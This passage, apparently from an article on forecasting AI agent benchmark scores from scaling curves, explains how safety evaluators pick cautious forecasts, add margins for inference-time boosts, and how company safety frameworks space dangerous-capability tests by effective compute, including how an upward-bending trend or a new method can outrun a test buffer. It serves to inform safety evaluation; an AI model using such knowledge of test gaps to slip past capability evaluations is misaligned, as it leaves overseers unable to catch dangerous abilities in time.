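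A data-scaling curve that is still rising shows that more data would help, but not whether spending the money on something else would help more. Song and colleagues gained 3.6 points from better task selection and another 3.6 from RL. If the curve's slope is three points per doubling, each of those gains is larger than the gain from doubling the data.

### An evaluator who must not miss a dangerous ability

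An evaluator who wants safeguards in place before a model becomes dangerous has to worry about forecasts that are too low. Since the evaluator can't count on performance reaching a ceiling, the sensible forecast is the highest one the evidence allows.

Suppose the evaluator will next test the invented agent at 4,000 steps, after a fourfold increase in training. A cautious developer would plan for a score of 59.9%, the forecast from the log-sigmoid with the low ceiling. The evaluator would start from the power law's forecast of 62.1%. With six checkpoints and a typical scatter of 1.5 points, the measured score has about a 5% chance of exceeding a correct forecast at that distance by 4.9 points or more, so the evaluator would add 4.9 points and plan for 67%.

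Users can also get higher scores from the same weights. Zeng and colleagues raised their agent's score from 38.0% to 47.0% by running it eight times on each task and having a second model choose which patch to submit. Song and colleagues used a similar method to raise theirs from 61.4% to 70.8%. Adding nine points for this brings the evaluator's figure to 76%, though that estimate is rough because the gains may not add up neatly and may shrink as the score nears its limit. Still, one team could reasonably plan for 60% and another for 76% from the same learning curve.

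Early safety frameworks from AI companies similarly spaced tests by effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2023) called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) called for them after every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) aimed for every sixfold increase. Anthropic also designed its tests to trigger below the level it considered dangerous, to leave a safety buffer. All three companies have since revised these documents.

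Spacing tests by a constant ratio suits a log-linear trend because the score then rises by the same number of points between tests. At three points per doubling, it rises 3 points between tests spaced twofold apart, 6 points at fourfold spacing and 7.8 at sixfold. With a buffer larger than this rise, testing would catch the agent in time if the trend held and the tests drew out its full ability. If the trend bends upward, the agent can use up the same buffer between two tests.

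Measures of effective compute are meant to account for better methods too, but a developer often learns how much a new method helps only after training with it. For a small open model, the correction can be large. Extending the Skywork-SWE curve in June 2025 and adding a ten-point safety margin would have given a prediction of about 51% for a 32B agent trained on 13,000 trajectories, but one scored 62.4% the next spring. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also called for tests every three months, to catch improvements that come without a large increase in training. A change of data, teacher or scaffold is a reason to test again immediately, even if little training has been added since the last test.
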